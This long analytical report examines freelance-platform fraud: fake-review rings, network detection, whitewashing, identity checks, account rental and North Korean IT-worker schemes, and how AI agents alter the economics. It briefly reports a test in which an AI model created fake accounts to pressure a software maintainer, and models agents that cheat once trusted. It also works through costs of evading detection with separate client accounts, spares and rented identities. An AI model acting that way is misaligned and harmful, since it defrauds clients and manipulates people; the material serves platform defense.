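One of their most useful measures was the clustering coefficient. For a given product, it is the share of possible pairs among its connected products that are also connected to each other. For freelancers, two accounts would be connected if they had a client in common. In the ring of five, every account shares clients with every other, so each has a coefficient of 1, the highest possible. An honest translator would have a lower coefficient, because most pairs of freelancers connected to the translator would have no client in common.

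He and colleagues trained models on 80 percent of the products and tested them on the rest. They scored each model by the chance that it would rank a random product with purchased fake reviews above a random competing product, where guessing would give 50 percent. The model that used only the network scored 89 percent. Details such as ratings and timing gave 87 percent, the text of the reviews 86 percent, and everything together 93 percent. The network model did only slightly better than the text model, but a seller can change the wording of a review much more easily than find new reviewers.

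Even the network model makes too many mistakes to justify automatic bans. It flagged about 80 percent of the buyers but also 16 percent of the competing products. Suppose it had the same rates on a platform with 10,000 freelancers, 500 of whom had fake reviews. It would correctly flag about 400 freelancers and wrongly flag about 1,500, so nearly four out of five flagged freelancers would be innocent. The true rate of wrongful flags may be lower, since some of the competing products could have bought reviews without the researchers knowing. But a platform should still treat a flag only as a reason to look more closely.

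Platforms could use this approach even without a list of known cheats. The researchers also looked for tight clusters among all 65,000 products in Amazon's home and kitchen category, which had 11 million reviews. According to UCLA Anderson Review, they flagged about 1,500 products, and their earlier model also classified a large share of these as probably having purchased reviews. That result is encouraging, but it is a model's prediction rather than direct evidence about those products.

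An operator who knows about such methods can avoid overlap by paying more. Giving a hundred freelancer accounts twenty fake reviews each takes 2,000 fake contracts, which cost $20,000 in fees at $10 each. If the same 20 client accounts hire all hundred freelancers, setting up those client accounts adds only $200, but the cluster is obvious. If each contract comes from a different client account, no two freelancers share a client, but setting up the client accounts adds $20,000. That roughly doubles the total cost to $400 per freelancer account, which the operator could still earn back in five jobs by the earlier estimate.

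So network analysis will catch operators who reuse client accounts, but it may miss patient ones unless new client accounts are expensive. The $10 figure is a guess, and the real cost depends mostly on how hard it is to get a separate payment method for each account. Even a careful operator leaves other traces, such as a run of clients who never hired anyone else. Many real clients hire only once, so one such client means little, but twenty in a row would be unusual.

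### What AI changes

AI makes a fake contract look more like a real one. A convincing fake needs a job post, a proposal, some messages, a finished file and a review that fits them. Writing all of that for 2,000 contracts would take people a lot of time, but an agent can do it automatically, vary the wording each time and invent a different business for every client. Reviews, the simplest part, were already cheap to buy from people. When Mayzlin and colleagues wrote their paper, people were advertising on Fiverr that they would write positive or negative hotel reviews for $5.

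Detectors that look for suspicious wording will probably lose the most effectiveness. Mayzlin and colleagues describe an earlier study whose researchers paid MTurk workers to write fake hotel reviews. The fake reviews were less specific than real ones about the hotel's layout, but their writers had never been there. A hotel employee could have described the rooms. Similarly, an agent that has just translated a manual can mention the manual's terminology and diagrams in its review. The translated file also exists, so an inspector who opened it would find a plausible translation.

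AI agents may be able to create the fake accounts as well as write the reviews. The UK AI Security Institute reported in 2026 that a model in one of its tests had made fake accounts to pressure a software maintainer.

But better text doesn't change where the money comes from. Each deposit has to come from a card or bank account and each payout has to go to one, and the platform has records of both. If the same few cards pay for all the contracts, or several clients log in from the freelancer's device, the platform can tell that the accounts are connected. Better text also doesn't change who hired whom, so the five accounts in the ring would still look like a closed group.

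An operator can hide these traces by borrowing cards or renting other people's accounts, but that costs money and relies on helpers who might keep the payment or report the scheme. The operator's main expenses thus shift from writing to payments and accounts, so a platform that monitors payments and accounts will lose less to AI than one that mainly reads reviews.

### When the client is an agent too

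Some AI agents already try to open client accounts for legitimate reasons. In *Upwork’s CEO on the AI agents that try to hire human workers* (Edgecliffe-Johnson, 2026), Hayden Brown said that agents with tasks they can't do themselves try to create an Upwork account and post a job for a human. The volume is small, and she said the agents are "not very good at it today" because they don't understand the work clearly enough. She expects demand from such clients to grow.

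Brown was talking about agents trying to get work done, and the interview gives no evidence that any of them were there to leave fake reviews. But an operator would need the same steps to automate the client's side of a fake contract. Posting a job for the operator's own freelancer account is also much easier than briefing a stranger, because that account will accept the job even if the agent doesn't understand the work well.

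If platforms welcome agents as clients, they also lose a simple warning sign. A client account run entirely by software is suspicious today, but once many honest businesses hire this way, platforms will have to judge such accounts by how they behave as customers. An agent that needs a manual translated will compare bids from strangers and sometimes complain about the result. A fake client in a ring will hire the same operator's freelancers every time and always praise their work.

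## Does the fear of losing a reputation still deter cheating when accounts can be replaced?

The fear of losing a good record still deters small frauds, but it deters large ones only if the record is slow and expensive to replace. An operator who can buy a new account and fill it with reviews has less to lose than a translator who has one account in her own name. Abandoning an account with a bad record and starting again under a new one is called whitewashing. Upwork tries to prevent it by allowing each person only one account for life, and lists "avoiding or hiding poor feedback" among its reasons for the rule. The rule works only if Upwork recognizes people who come back under a new account.

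### Why honest newcomers pay for cheap names

In *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, Friedman and Resnick (2001) modeled a large community of strangers who can change their names for free. In each round, players meet in random pairs and choose whether to cooperate or cheat. If both cooperate, each gets 1 point, and if both cheat, they get nothing. If only one cheats, the cheater gets 2 points and the victim loses 1. Everyone can look up what a name has done, but not who is behind it. After each round, some players leave and newcomers replace them.

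With permanent names, honesty is easy to sustain. Players cheat anyone who cheated in the previous round, so a cheat gains 1 point now and loses 2 in the next round. If players can change names freely, a cheat can return as a newcomer and escape the punishment. The community can prevent this if veterans often cheat newcomers, who have to accept it for a round before they count as veterans themselves. A cheat who starts over then loses as much as they gained by cheating.

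Honest newcomers also start at this disadvantage. Friedman and Resnick proved that no stable arrangement can do much better in a large community where people occasionally make mistakes. Veterans must earn more than newcomers by a certain margin, or somebody would cheat and return under a new identity. The least wasteful way to create that margin is to transfer points from newcomers to veterans. It would be gentler to distrust newcomers only after a round in which some veteran had cheated, but in a large community somebody slips up in almost every round, so newcomers would hardly ever benefit.

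If a share α of the players is new in each round, the best possible average is 1 − α / (2 − α) points per round. With 10 percent newcomers that is 0.947, so distrust lowers the average to about 5 percent below full cooperation. The loss is small because cheating in this game gains only as much as one honest exchange. Where a single fraud can gain more, the dues have to be higher.

A laboratory experiment supports the theory. In *Identity changes and the efficiency of reputation systems*, Wibral (2014) compared two markets, one of which let sellers erase their ratings and start over. In that market, buyers trusted sellers less, especially new ones, and sellers were less trustworthy. But buyers still gained on average from trusting, and sellers seemed more trustworthy than they would have been without a reputation system.

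Galdin and Silbert measured an advantage for workers with a high reputation on Freelancer.com. Like dues for newcomers, this advantage discourages workers from replacing their accounts. Clients may only have doubted newcomers' skills, but starting over still put a worker at a disadvantage. Since clients preferred even a poor reputation to none, a worker with mediocre ratings had little reason to open a new account. Whitewashing, or replacing an account to escape its record, makes more sense for an operator whose account the platform is about to suspend.

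Treating newcomers better gives users more reason to whitewash, that is, to replace a badly rated account with a new one. *Social Norms for Online Communities* (2011) models a reputation scale with four levels and shows that a higher starting level increases both the community's total welfare and the incentive to whitewash. *Socially-Optimal Design of Service Exchange Platforms with Imperfect Monitoring* (2013) proposes a rating system that narrows the gap between users with low and high ratings. A user with a low rating then gains little from a new account, so even a modest barrier to opening one prevents whitewashing. But a bad rating also becomes a weaker punishment, which is more appropriate for honest mistakes than for deliberate fraud.

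### When does cheating pay?

Suppose that an operator who cheats a client will lose the account and have to open another. Cheating pays if the one-time gain exceeds the earnings lost while rebuilding the record plus the cost of the new account:

G > (w − w₀) × (δ + δ² + … + δⁿ) + c

G is the extra profit from cheating instead of working honestly. An established account earns w per job, while a new one costs c to open and earns only w₀ per job for its first n jobs. The discount factor δ is how much the operator values money from the next job compared with money from the current one.

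Suppose an established account earns $40 a job, a new one earns $10 for each of its first ten jobs, and the operator discounts each future job by a further 2 percent. An operator who has to replace an account then loses $30 on each of ten jobs, or about $269 after discounting. If the new account itself costs $10, cheating is profitable once it gains more than $279.

That loss is enough to deter a single fraud on a small job. Suppose the $40 is the profit on a $200 job. An operator who skips the work and sends a worthless file gains an extra $160 if the client pays, which is less than the loss. But two such frauds at the same time gain $320, and an operator whose agent runs many jobs in parallel can cheat on all of them before the first review appears. Because of escrow, each file has to look good enough to pass a quick check, which is easy for an agent to achieve.

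Deterrence is even weaker if clients don't always notice the fraud. If they notice half the time, the expected loss from one fraud falls from $279 to about $140. They also have to notice before the feedback deadline. If a German customer finds a dangerous error in the manual three months later, the translator's rating may never fall.

If the operator could not return at all, it would lose $40 on every future job. That loss is worth $1,960 at the same discount rate, about seven times the cost of rebuilding. Most of a platform's power to deter fraud in this example therefore depends on keeping cheats out permanently.

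Eschenbaum and Liebert (2022), in *Dealing with Uncertainty*, measured the cost of starting over in a market without legal contracts, the online trade in illegal drugs. In March 2015, the administrators of Evolution, one of the two dominant marketplaces, shut it down and stole their users' money. Some sellers moved to its rival, Agora, where they had to open new accounts without ratings. Eschenbaum and Liebert recognized them by the encryption keys they used on both sites. The sellers' prices fell by up to 9 percent and took 12 to 13 weeks to recover, and sellers lost an average of about $4,800 in revenue.

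This is much more than $269, but the sellers were mostly highly rated, and revenue isn't profit. They also hadn't cheated anyone, and some buyers may have recognized them because they kept the same keys. A cheat who had to hide any connection to the old account might have lost more. An AI operator might recover faster than the drug sellers did, since an agent can do ten small jobs in a day if it can find clients.

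### How spare accounts reduce the loss

An operator can build a spare account in case the first one is lost. The more of the ten low-paid jobs the spare account has already done, the less the operator loses by switching to it.

| Low-paid jobs the spare has already done | Earnings lost after the switch |
|---|---|
| 0 | $269 |
| 5 | $141 |
| 8 | $58 |
| 10 | $0 |

A spare account would not help a translator who already works full time. Each $10 job she did on it would replace a $40 job, so she would lose the same income, only earlier. An AI operator can do both jobs at once, and its main cost is replacing the spare after using it. At the prices assumed in the previous section, ten fake reviews cost $100, or $200 with a separate client account for each. The operator would then cheat for any gain above that cost, instead of above $279. It might also rent a spare from a verified person, although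 Upwork's *Represent yourself authentically* forbids sharing or selling accounts.

A spare account reduces the operator's loss only if it would otherwise be idle. If both accounts could be earning $40 a job, losing either one still costs the operator $269. Spare accounts therefore help most when an operator has more accounts than suitable jobs, which is probably common because agents can do few freelance projects well.

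### When a better reputation makes cheating more tempting

So far, the gain from cheating has been a fixed amount. In practice, a better record also attracts bigger jobs, which give an operator more to steal. Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli (2026), in *Tempting the Agent*, model this for open markets where anyone can register an AI agent without proving who controls it, such as those built on the Ethereum blockchain's ERC-8004 standard. They don't model a platform like Upwork, which can check documents, hold payments and suspend people. Their model works as follows:

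1. An agent's record has a level F, which measures how good its ratings are, and a maturity M, which measures how much evidence supports them. Both run from 0 to 1.
2. The record attracts an amount of business v(F, M) in each period. In the simulations, v is the square root of F × M, so an agent with a level of 0.9 gets three times as much business at a maturity of 0.9 as at 0.1.
3. An honest agent earns a fee f on each dollar of business and decides how much effort to put into quality. Good work improves F, and continued business increases M.
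4. An agent that cheats takes a larger share θ of the business once. It then pays a reset cost and continues with a worse record, either under a new name or under the old one.
5. The market may require a deposit in proportion to the agent's business. A cheat forfeits the deposit, while an honest agent only loses the use of the money.

The agent chooses whatever is worth most over its lifetime, valuing each period at β times the one before. When records change very slowly and there is no deposit, a better reputation makes cheating more tempting if

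θ > f / (1 − β)

The right-hand side is the value of earning the fee on one dollar of business in every period from now on. If an agent can steal more than that from each dollar, growth adds more to the gain from cheating than to the value of staying honest.

The table puts the model's baseline figures into dollars. A cheat takes 70 percent of the current business, an honest agent earns 6 percent, and β is 0.9. A perfect record brings in $10,000 of business per period. Starting over costs $500 and leaves the agent with $100 of business per period. Each dollar of deposit costs an honest agent 3 cents per period. For simplicity, an honest agent's record stays the same and good work costs nothing extra.

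| Business per period | Deposit | Value of staying honest | Value of cheating once and starting over |
|---|---|---|---|
| $4,000 | None | $2,400 | $2,354 |
| $10,000 | None | $6,000 | $6,554 |
| $4,000 | 10% | $2,280 | $1,951 |
| $10,000 | 10% | $5,700 | $5,551 |

Without a deposit, the smaller agent does slightly better by staying honest, but the larger one does better by cheating, so the most trusted agents are the most dangerous. A deposit of 10 percent or more patience would make honesty the better choice for both. If β were 0.95, honesty would be worth $12,000 to the larger agent even without a deposit.

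However, deposits make each extra dollar of business less profitable, so an honest agent has less reason to do good work to attract more of it. Gatta and colleagues conclude that a market should set the deposit no higher than needed to prevent cheating. They also assume that someone can establish that an agent cheated, which is hard when the fraud is an undetected error in a translation.

Closing an account after a proven fraud usually deters cheating more than a bad review does, even if the operator can open another account. One terrible review hardly hurts an account with 500 good jobs, so its operator may have no need to replace it. If the account is closed, the operator loses that record and has to start again under a new name.

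The model leaves out luck in ratings, fake reviews and operators with several accounts. The simple rule about temptation fails in some of the simulations where records change quickly. Escrow normally prevents a freelancer on Upwork from stealing 70 percent of a client's money. But a freelancer with an excellent record may get larger contracts and more confidential files, so a weaker form of the same temptation could exist there.

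Friedman and Resnick also considered deposits but focused more on entry fees, which don't require anyone to judge misconduct. They found that because a given sum matters more to some people than to others, a fee high enough to deter a wealthy cheat would exclude poorer people who are honest. On a labor platform, a $200 fee could keep out a beginner but would hardly deter an operator who expected to make thousands from fraud.

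Friedman and Resnick preferred to have an intermediary issue each person a single permanent pseudonym for each community, without revealing who holds it. Honest people would choose to use one, so others could reasonably distrust anyone who didn't. They expected most people to be very reluctant to lend their identity, but the market in rented accounts calls that assumption into question.

### When one link can close every account

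An operator running AI agents on a hundred accounts has less to fear from losing one than a translator who depends on a single account to pay the rent. The operator also learns more from the loss, because if a client catches one agent inventing a reference, the operator can correct all the others the same day.

But an operator's accounts may share payment details, devices or other traces. Fraud on one account can then lead the platform to the rest, and the operator loses them all at once. According to Amazon Mechanical Turk's *MTurk Worker Tips* (2019), if a worker had forgotten about an old account, MTurk kept the most active one open and closed the others. If it concluded that someone was using numerous accounts to manipulate the site, it could close all of them without warning.

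The danger of a link can easily outweigh the benefit of having spares. Suppose an operator has N earning accounts and a spare that costs $100 to replace. If a client exposes a fraud on one account, the platform discovers the link to the others with probability s. The operator's expected loss is then

(1 − s) × $100 + s × N × $269

Someone with a single account and no spare loses $269. An operator with N accounts has more to lose than that if s, the chance that the platform connects its accounts, is greater than 169 / (269N − 100). This threshold is about 14 percent for 5 accounts, 6.5 percent for 10 and 0.6 percent for 100. A large operator that wants to keep its accounts should therefore be careful even if the platform rarely connects them.

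An operator who plans to leave can cheat on all its accounts at the same time. It expects to lose them all anyway, so it no longer matters whether the platform can link them. Ten accounts bring ten times the gain and ten times the loss, so cheating is profitable under the same condition as with one account. The administrators of Evolution, a darknet market, did something similar when they took everyone's money at once. Against this kind of fraud, platforms have to rely on delaying payments and stopping the operator from coming back.

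The threat of closure also deters fraud only if honest work makes closure less likely. If a platform closes linked accounts whether or not they have cheated, the operator has less reason to protect their records. Suppose each job carries an 8 percent risk that the platform will close everything. Combined with the original 2 percent discount, this leads the operator to discount future earnings by about 10 percent per job. The value of the earnings it would lose by rebuilding one account then falls from $269 to $176, so smaller frauds become worthwhile. Platforms still have good reasons to close such accounts, but they should expect operators who fear closure to cheat while they still can. Closing all the accounts at once and without warning, as MTurk reserved the right to do, gives operators less time to cheat first.

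Drug sellers seem to have similarly weighed the value of their record against the risk of being linked to their old accounts. TNW (2017) reported that 54 percent of the sellers who moved from the marketplaces AlphaBay and Hansa to a third one, Dream Market, kept their usernames and encryption keys to avoid losing customers. After news of a police sting, more sellers started with blank accounts. An operator of AI workers that starts over with blank accounts gives up its records but makes its accounts harder to connect.

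## Can identity checks tie each account to one real person?

Identity checks can usually show that an account had a real person behind it on the day of the check, but not who or what has done the work since. People sell and rent out verified accounts, and for years North Korean programmers have used other people's names to win remote work, some of it on Upwork and Freelancer.com. An operator of AI workers could also use other people's names in exchange for a share of the earnings. The checks are a bigger obstacle for an AI agent without a human helper.

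### What the platforms check

Most platforms ask for a government ID and a new photo of its holder. Some also check a phone number or an address. The timing of these requests varies more across platforms than the information requested.

| Platform | What a worker has to show | When |
|---|---|---|
| Upwork | Government ID, and in some cases a video call or phone photo, a phone number or proof of location | When Upwork asks, or by choice in return for a badge |
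| Fiverr | Phone number, personal or business details, ID and a selfie | Before a newcomer's listings appear in the catalog |
| Freelancer.com | ID, a photo of the worker with the ID and a personal code, proof of address | By choice, but required for some kinds of withdrawal |
| Prolific | ID and a selfie video | On joining, with face scans at intervals afterwards |
| MTurk, before it closed | Tax details and an automated identity check | Before the first task |

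Upwork may ask freelancers to verify their identity when they join, apply for a job open only to people in the United States, or return from a suspension. It also asks when it detects a possible mismatch, and it rechecks some people periodically. Freelancers who don't comply within seven days can't send proposals, accept offers or withdraw money. The names on the ID, the payout method and the tax details all have to match, which makes it harder to use a stranger's passport on an account that pays somebody else. Freelancers can also request a check for 35 Connects, the tokens they spend on proposals.

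Fiverr's *Verifying your identity as a new freelancer* describes an earlier check, for which some newcomers pay a one-time fee. Fiverr keeps the images for only 30 days but retains the person's name, date of birth and a scrambled version of the ID number for longer. These records should help it notice when somebody uses the same document for a second account, and so help stop both Sybil attacks and whitewashing.

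Freelancer.com's undated guide, *Know Your Customer Program (KYC)*, advises freelancers to complete the identity check right after registering. It says the company may require the check for security or when a freelancer withdraws money through PayPal and certain other services. If these rules still apply, a freelancer could bid, work and collect reviews before proving who they are.

### Did more verification reduce fraud on Upwork?

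Upwork (2026) reports that the number of identity-verified freelancers rose by 22 percent in 2025, after the company began offering voluntary checks earlier. Proposals from freelancers it considered bad actors fell by 82 percent that year. Upwork credits the fall to its defenses in general, so it can't be attributed to identity checks alone. In 2025 the company also introduced automated detection of unauthorized bots and of attempts to move conversations off the platform, and added more checks at sign-in.

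A voluntary check is unlikely to have caused most of the fall, because a fraudster can decline it. Offers from malicious client accounts fell even more, by 91 percent, even though the 22 percent rise in verification was only among freelancers. The rise is also hard to interpret without knowing how many people Upwork had already verified. If the total number of freelancers stayed the same, the verified share could have gone from 10 to 12 percent or from 70 to 85 percent.

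More importantly for AI workers, the 82 percent figure covers only the bad actors that Upwork recognized. A rented account whose AI agent delivers decent logos and draws no complaints would count as an honest freelancer. If the account's owner had bought the badge, the account would also be part of the 22 percent.

### What a completed check leaves open

Suppose the manufacturer from earlier sections hires a translator with a verification badge. The badge means that a person with a valid ID once showed their face to Upwork or its verification company. It doesn't prove that this person translated the German manual. The manufacturer can't investigate further, because clients see only that a freelancer passed verification, not the documents.

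A translator can verify her own identity and then forward every job to an AI agent. Even a perfect identity check, repeated any number of times, would not detect this, because the name, face and bank account are all hers.

Around 2020, Amazon Mechanical Turk's *Important updates on MTurk marketplace integrity, Worker identity and Requester tools* described fairly thorough identity checks. Every US worker completed a tax interview and provided official identification, a phone check helped keep accounts unique, and MTurk periodically audited accounts for false, reused or cloned identities. It also worked with other companies to shut down websites where worker accounts changed hands. Yet in 2025 Xu and Malkin found widespread AI use on MTurk. Some of those accounts may have been used by someone other than the registered worker, but a properly identified person can paste in a chatbot's answer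 just as easily.

Identity checks are more useful once something has gone wrong, because they give the platform a name. Under the European Union's Digital Services Act, Fiverr also shows EU customers the name, address and business email of freelancers who count as traders. An EU client who discovers an error in a manual after six months therefore at least knows where to send a complaint, but it may not reach the right person if someone other than the named freelancer controls the account.

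### The market in verified accounts

Account rental is the main weakness of identity checks, because the person who passes the check is real and cooperates with whoever uses the account. AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers* investigates this market in AI-training work, where people write and label training material for language models. Most of the trade was in accounts on Outlier, a platform owned by Scale AI, one of the organizations behind the Remote Labor Index. Outlier sets pay by the customary rates in a worker's country, so an account registered in Europe or the United States is worth much more than an Indian one, and people in poorer countries have a strong reason to rent one.

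The reporters, Michael Bird and Nathan Schepers, followed an advertisement on Facebook to a WhatsApp group with about 1,000 members. Posing as a man with Spanish residency, they met somebody who wanted to open an Outlier account in their name. He said he prepared ten false accounts a day. They broke off contact when Outlier asked for a photo ID.

They also tried to buy an account. A seller asked for $70 and claimed that the account paid $35 an hour. They paid him the $70 and then another $30 he asked for, but refused when he asked for $50 more, and they never received the account. Somebody else offered them access to an Indian account for $25.

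These are asking prices in a market full of fraud, so they are weak evidence of what a working account costs. At $35 an hour, a buyer would have earned back the price of the European account in two hours, which is reason to doubt the offer.

Renting makes more sense for both sides, because the owner has a reason to keep the account working. The reporters posed as a Romanian account owner, offered 40 percent of the earnings to whoever did the work, and spoke to six interested people, all in Kenya. One said he already worked through a Canadian account and kept half the pay. Another showed evidence of work on an Italian account. A third, who said he managed a team of workers, complained that Outlier had blocked 40 of his accounts for reasons he couldn't work out.

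The 40 blocked accounts suggest that one person can collect many identities, but also that a platform can find them. Outlier told AlgorithmWatch that every contributor has to pass identity verification and that it investigates suspicious accounts. It didn't directly answer whether it could be certain that the people who signed up were the ones doing the work.

Many people who share accounts don't think of themselves as criminals. AlgorithmWatch describes families who take turns on one account, and delivery riders who lend theirs to undocumented migrants, sometimes for free. An operator of AI agents would be entering a market where lending accounts is already normal. Account owners might not know the borrower was using an agent, and might not care as long as they were paid.

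### Do repeat checks stop rental?

A platform can make accounts harder to rent out by asking the owner to verify their identity again. Prolific does the most to recheck owners. According to its *Why have I been asked to recheck my identity?*, Prolific may ask a participant for a face scan after they complete a study. They have one hour to begin and another hour to finish. Anyone who misses the deadline loses access to new studies until they repeat the phone check, the ID check and an introductory study. If the face doesn't match the ID, Prolific may never restore the account, though the participant can still withdraw their existing balance.

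The scan shows only that an account's owner was available shortly after a submission, so Prolific goes too far when it tells researchers that accounts "cannot be shared, rented, or sold". Someone who rents out an account and keeps a phone nearby can pass the scan without having seen the study. AlgorithmWatch found Prolific accounts advertised for sale but, given its experience with the $70 account, an advertisement is weak evidence that the account existed or worked.

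Repeat scans should work much better against sold accounts, whose owners have already been paid and are no longer involved. They also make it laborious to run many rented accounts. Suppose an operator rents 100 accounts, each gets one scan a month, and each owner responds in time to nine requests out of ten. The operator then has to reach an owner within the hour about three times a day. Over a year, owners miss about 120 of the 1,200 scans, and each missed scan requires another full verification. That work may not be worthwhile for an operator whose agents answer surveys at $1 or $2 each, but it might be on a freelance platform where one job pays $200.

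Upwork's seven-day deadline gives an account owner far more time than Prolific's one-hour deadline. A shorter deadline would be harder on operators, but also on honest freelancers who are traveling, ill or without a working phone.

Stricter security controls can lose a platform business, as Freelancer.com recently found. The value of work on its marketplace fell by 20 percent in the first half of 2026. Freelancer's *Interim Report* (2026) attributes the decline mainly to login difficulties after it introduced stronger security controls, a loss of traffic from a search engine, and changes to its recruiting service. Hill, in *Freelancer Pairs 31% Volume Growth With Marketplace Repair Plan*, adds that the controls reduced fraud, and that the fall was about 12 percent after adjusting for exchange rates. The controls applied to logins rather than ID documents, and nobody has published how much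 of the loss they caused. But a platform that loses honest customers every time it interrupts them will be reluctant to require weekly face scans.

### North Korea's borrowed freelancers

The closest real case to an operator with a hundred false personas is North Korea's program of remote IT workers. The Fortune article *Fake LinkedIn profiles, Webex, and Fiverr* (Gerut, 2025) describes how the state has sent thousands of trained developers to China and Russia to take jobs at foreign companies under false identities. The scheme began around 2018. The United Nations has estimated that it earns $250 million to $600 million a year, of which the workers keep 10 to 30 percent.

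Because of sanctions, these workers can't apply under their own names, so they need other people's. Oleksandr Didenko, a Ukrainian, sold them through a website called Upworksell.com. According to SecurityWeek, his customers could buy or rent the stolen identities of US citizens and use them on freelance platforms. CyberScoop reports that over six years he created more than 2,500 fraudulent accounts on freelance sites, payment services, email providers and social media. The US Justice Department said he managed as many as 871 identities. It seized the website in May 2024, and Didenko later received a five-year prison sentence.

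The Justice Department says that Didenko's customers earned hundreds of thousands of dollars. If that covers all of them, even $900,000 would average only about $1,000 per identity, so many of the identities probably never won much work.

Didenko also supported at least three laptop farms, which are homes where a helper keeps employers' computers running so that a worker abroad appears to be in the country. *Two arrested as DOJ takes down laptop farms* (Greig, 2026) reports that authorities raided more than 40 homes in Texas in September 2026 and seized 187 laptops and other devices. Prosecutors also charged two Americans with helping North Koreans earn more than $3 million from about 70 companies, or roughly $43,000 per company. That is far more than $1,000 per identity, probably because salaried jobs last longer and pay more than small contracts. Researchers expect the disruption to be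 short-lived, according to iTnews' *US raids 40 laptop farms for North Korean IT workers*.

According to the Justice Department, besides collecting pay, some workers in the scheme stole confidential data from their employers and used it for extortion.

### From stolen names to willing helpers

More recently, North Koreans have also recruited people to lend their names. Heiner, an investigator with the Security Alliance, found that this had become common since 2024. Recruiters approach people through Upwork, Freelancer.com and other sites and offer to "collaborate". The helper opens an account or hands over an existing one, passes the identity check in person, and typically keeps 20 percent of the North Korean worker's earnings. Clients pay the helper, so the name on the payout account matches the name on the ID.

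Some of the helpers seem not to have understood what they were part of. Many came from Ukraine and the Philippines, and the offer often appealed to people with low incomes. One recruiter approached users of a website for people with disabilities. In another case, a man lent his own identity and his brother's for work on Freelancer.com.

One worker used somebody else's identity to pose as an Illinois architect on Upwork and delivered plans to a client, claiming to follow the state's residential building standards. Heiner's evidence includes the client's reply about the completed plans. If a house based on those plans proved unsafe, the client could find only the person whose name was on the account.

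Platforms caught some of these accounts. Upwork blocked one Ukrainian woman's account after the worker behind it had been active for at least 19 hours. But Heiner found that when a platform blocks an account, the recruiter often suggests that the helper ask a relative or friend to open a new one.

This undermines Upwork's rule that each person gets only one account for life. The rule bans the person on the ID, who may have earned a few hundred dollars, and leaves the operator free to return under another name. In the previous section's example, a new account costs $10. If having to find a new helper raises that to $100, the gain needed to make cheating worthwhile rises only from $279 to $369, far below the $1,960 the operator would lose if the ban applied to it.

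### How long can a false persona last?

Group-IB, a security company, followed a network of North Korean personas that dated back to at least 2021 and was still active in March 2026. It started from accounts that the software company GitLab had exposed and found many more that had survived on other sites. One account on GitHub, a site where programmers publish their code, described its owner as an Argentine web developer in October 2023 and as a Texan in May 2024, though the claimed skills had hardly changed.

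The network kept its personas in folders with photographs, CVs, payment accounts and, in one case, a fabricated California driver's license. Someone connected to the network was trying to buy verified Upwork accounts in 2021. According to a file on another persona, its Upwork account came from an account broker, though Group-IB couldn't confirm the sale.

A false persona doesn't have to be convincing in every detail to be useful. One persona lived in Serbia according to some documents and in the Philippines according to others. A client who compared the documents would have noticed, but a client with fifty proposals to read is unlikely to compare them.

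The five-year figure applies to the network, not to any single freelance account. Individual personas came and went, and GitHub doesn't check identities the way Upwork does for its freelancers. Investigators also write mostly about the networks they have found, which may be the careless ones. We can conclude that an organized group can keep winning work despite repeated exposure, but we don't know how long a typical borrowed account survives.

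### What changes when AI does the work

North Korean workers already use AI to manage their personas. Group-IB found prompts that helped them write job applications in natural-sounding English, and a collection of answers sorted by skill and platform. In April 2025, Okta's *How AI services power the DPRK’s IT contracting scams* described tools that translated conversations, filled in applications and gathered the messages of many personas in one place. Okta, which sells login and identity software, could see which services people signed in to but not what they did there, so some of these uses are educated guesses. It concluded that AI helped workers with few skills and little English hold programming jobs long enough to be worth the effort.

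In these cases, people still did much of the work, and a state organized them, trained them and took most of their pay. An ordinary operator has no such organization but also has less to hide. Someone in Canada or Poland who wants to run an agent on Upwork can open the first account under their own name and needs to borrow names only for any others.

The more important difference is what limits the number of accounts. Every North Korean persona needed a person to do the work and an identity to do it under. AI agents can replace the worker but not the identity, so an operator could run a hundred agents from one office but would still need a hundred people's documents and faces. Identity checks therefore become more important as agents improve, because identities may be the only part of the business that doesn't get cheaper.

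The owner's share can easily cost the operator more than the agent does. If the owner takes a share k of each payment and the agent costs A per successful job, the operator profits only on jobs that pay more than A / (1 − k), ignoring the platform's fees. The table uses shares reported or offered in the cases above and one from Gerut's article. The agent cost of $206 is one of the maximum costs from the earlier table on choosing jobs, and $20 is an assumed cost for a cheaper agent.

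| Owner's share of the pay | Where it comes from | Break-even payment if the agent costs $206 | Break-even payment if the agent costs $20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | Freelance accounts lent to North Koreans | $258 | $25 |
| 30% | An American recruited as a stand-in for North Koreans | $294 | $29 |
| 50% | A Canadian account for AI training | $412 | $40 |
| 60% | AlgorithmWatch's own advertisement | $515 | $50 |

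An operator using the expensive agent can afford to rent an account only for fairly large projects, while one using the cheap agent can afford it for nearly any job. On a $200 job won through an account rented at 20 percent of the job's price, an operator using the cheap agent pays $40 for the account and $20 for the work.

These shares come from arrangements between people, and owners might accept a smaller share from an agent that works around the clock. But an operator can't offer too little, because the owner controls the bank account and can always prove to the platform that the worker account is theirs. An owner who feels cheated can lock the operator out, keep the next payment or report the operator. This may protect clients a little, because an operator won't want to spend years building a record that the owner can take away.

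Identity checks also do less to stop the fake reviews described earlier, because most of the checks apply to workers. Upwork requires additional verification from clients that it considers high-risk, but a client account that posts and pays for a $50 translation job has done nothing suspicious. If each of the twenty client accounts in the earlier example needed a willing person with an ID, at perhaps $100 each, the accounts would cost $2,000 instead of $200, and few operators would pay that much for twenty reviews. Verifying clients might therefore protect ratings better than verifying freelancers a second time, but it would also drive away some honest clients, who can hire elsewhere.

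### Can a fake face pass the check?

An operator that could reliably invent a person wouldn't have to share its earnings with anyone. The North Korean cases include several attempts to invent one. Heiner found that one recruiter had apparently used VerifTools, an illegal marketplace for forged documents that Dutch and US authorities have since taken down. Okta reports that people strongly suspected of being North Korean personas used live deepfakes (artificial video of another person's face) in job interviews.

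But an interview is easier to pass than an identity check. An interviewer usually has nothing to compare with the face on a video call, while a verification service compares the face with an ID and may ask the person to move. According to Prolific's *Verifying your identity FAQ*, participants have to turn their head slowly from left to right in the selfie video. Okta's observations don't show whether the same deepfakes would have passed such a test. There is little public evidence on how often fakes get through labor platforms' checks, and even the platforms and their verification companies don't know how many they miss.

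The forgeries that investigators describe also weren't very good. Heiner could tell the recruiter's forged documents from genuine ones because the genuine ones had natural shadows, folds and reflections. The forgeries were made with image tools from 2025 or earlier, so this difference may not last. Bojan Simic, who founded an identity verification company, told Gerut that imitating a voice on the phone had gone from manual to fully automated in about two and a half years. A security officer at a Japanese bank had told Simic that he used to worry little about fraudulent calls because most hackers didn't speak Japanese. Now AI lets them speak it fluently.

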